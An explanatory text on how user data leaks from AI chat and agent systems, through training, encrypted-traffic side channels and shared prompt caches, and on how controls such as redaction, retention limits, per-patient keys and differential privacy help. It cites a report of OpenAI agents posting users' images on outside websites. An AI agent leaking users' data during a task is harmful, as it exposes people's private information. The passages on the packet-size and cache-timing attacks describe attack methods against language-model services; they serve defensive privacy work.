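A stored chat is system-level data, but once a company trains a model on it, information from the chat may also leak at the model level. Before training, the company copies a selection of chats into a training set, and staff or contractors may then read and rate them. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information.

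Deleting a log after training doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose the company copies a chat into its training set on day 10, the user deletes the chat on day 20, and the log disappears on day 50. The model will still learn from the chat unless the company also removes it from the training set before training begins. After that, the reliable way to remove its effect is to retrain without the chat, starting from a point before the model processed it. Mireshghallah and Li note that Grok users can stop future training on their data but can't withdraw what earlier models have learned. The EU forced X to delete data it had collected unlawfully between May and August 2024, but only for Europeans.

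Raw agent logs would be especially risky training data because they repeat the same records. If the clinic fine-tuned a model for three passes on a log that held the knee patient's record eight times, the model would process the record 24 times. Repetition made documents much easier to identify in the OLMo 2 experiment, so removing duplicates would reduce the risk considerably. Differentially private training that protects all of a patient's records together would also limit the effect of repetition, but it can't repair an existing model.

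### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without access to a log. Encryption hides the words sent between the clinic and its model provider, but not the size and timing of the packets. Chatbots usually send their replies a few tokens at a time, so the sequence of packet sizes reflects the lengths of the words.

Microsoft researchers measured this leak in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about a sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from thousands of unrelated questions using only packet sizes and arrival times. Across 28 language models, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers then simulated an observer who sees 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the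 topic. For many models, the attack found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

An internet provider, or someone on the clinic's Wi-Fi, could in principle use the same method to look for conversations about depression. The observer would first have to choose the topic and gather training examples from the same model. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to the stream to disguise the packet sizes. The researchers found that such measures weakened the attack but didn't eliminate it.

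Timing can also reveal what other customers have sent. Providers often store a model's work on the beginning of a prompt in a cache and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. If all customers share this cache, an attacker can send a prompt with a guessed opening and measure the delay before the reply starts. A short delay suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

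Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this delay at 17 providers, using a statistical test to separate it from ordinary variation. They detected caching at eight providers and caches shared between customers at seven, including OpenAI. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them. An attacker must guess the opening of a prompt exactly, which is unlikely for a free-form conversation but much easier for a form in which only the patient's name and diagnosis vary. Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak between customers, but the provider then has to repeat some work.

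### Matching controls to these leaks

| Control | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recording less | Theft of stored data, court orders, later training | An intruder who copies live requests |
| Redacting before writing | Open storage, curious staff | Details that the redaction software doesn't recognise |
| Short retention | A single theft, court orders that arrive later | Open storage that keeps refilling |
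| Separate encryption keys | Stolen disks and backups | A server that decrypts data for anyone who logs in |
| Restricted staff access | Browsing by employees | A stolen administrator password |
| Differential privacy for usage statistics | Inferences from published counts | Theft of the logs behind the counts |
| Padded replies and separate caches | Traffic and timing leaks | Anything in the logs |

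Recording less comes first because it protects against the most kinds of leak and doesn't depend on what anyone does later. For instance, the clinic could save its assistant's final tool call and discard the nine earlier context windows. But requests still pass through the provider's servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into the company's servers and could have watched live requests, even those in a "confidential" mode. The intruder also took chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents.

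Redaction has to happen before the software writes to the log. If the clinic stores the full text and cleans it overnight, the diagnosis stays on disk all day and may be copied into a backup. Passwords and access keys should be redacted too, because they can give access to other data stores. After the break-in, NEAR AI had to revoke two customers' keys because its logs contained them. Some details can be made vaguer instead of removed. For example, a weather service works nearly as well with a city as with exact coordinates. Shabista's team built a program that makes details vaguer in outgoing tool calls.

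If the clinic encrypts each patient's logs with a separate key, it can destroy a patient's key to make every encrypted copy of her logs unreadable, including copies in old backups. This works only if nobody has copied the key or the decrypted text. This encryption would not have protected the users of Chat & Ask AI if the server decrypted their messages for anyone it accepted as an authenticated user.

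Differential privacy suits questions about usage. Suppose the supplier of the clinic's software publishes the weekly number of patients whose bookings mentioned mental health. If each patient counts at most once a week, removing one patient changes the number by at most 1. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε makes the count differentially private. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. That hardly matters for a count of 4,000 across all the supplier's clinics, but it would obscure a count of 12 at a single clinic. The privacy losses add up to ε = 5.2 over a year of weekly counts, so the supplier might do better to publish monthly.

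### The conflict with auditing

Detailed logs are often the only way to find out that an agent leaked something. Antipov (2026), in *OpenAI не уследила за пользовательскими изображениями. Агенты буквально вынесли их в интернет*, reports that after OpenAI's agents posted users' images on outside websites, investigators learned the scale of the leak only from old logs. If OpenAI had deleted every log after a week, it might never have known how many images to look for. Where the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act apply, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

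Auditors can do much of their work without the disclosed data. The clinic could record who asked for the booking, which fields the assistant read, which tool it called and who received the result, but leave out the values in those fields. To trace one phone number through the logs, it could store a fingerprint of the number, computed with a secret key. A fingerprint computed without a key would offer little protection, because a computer can quickly try all ten billion ten-digit numbers.

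In the case that started the clinic's trouble, a log of field names would show that the assistant had put 64 characters in a free-text box, but not that they mentioned depression. The clinic could use software to check the text before discarding it and record only whether it contained a diagnosis. But if the software missed "under treatment for low mood", nobody could discover the mistake afterwards.

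A reasonable compromise is to keep the field-level log for as long as audits require and the full text for perhaps two weeks. The full text would be encrypted with a separate key that could be used only with two people's approval. During those two weeks, staff would compare a random sample of outgoing messages with the software's verdicts. The clinic would have to accept that it may be unable to reconstruct a leak discovered after the text is deleted, and that a court could still order it to hand over the text before then.
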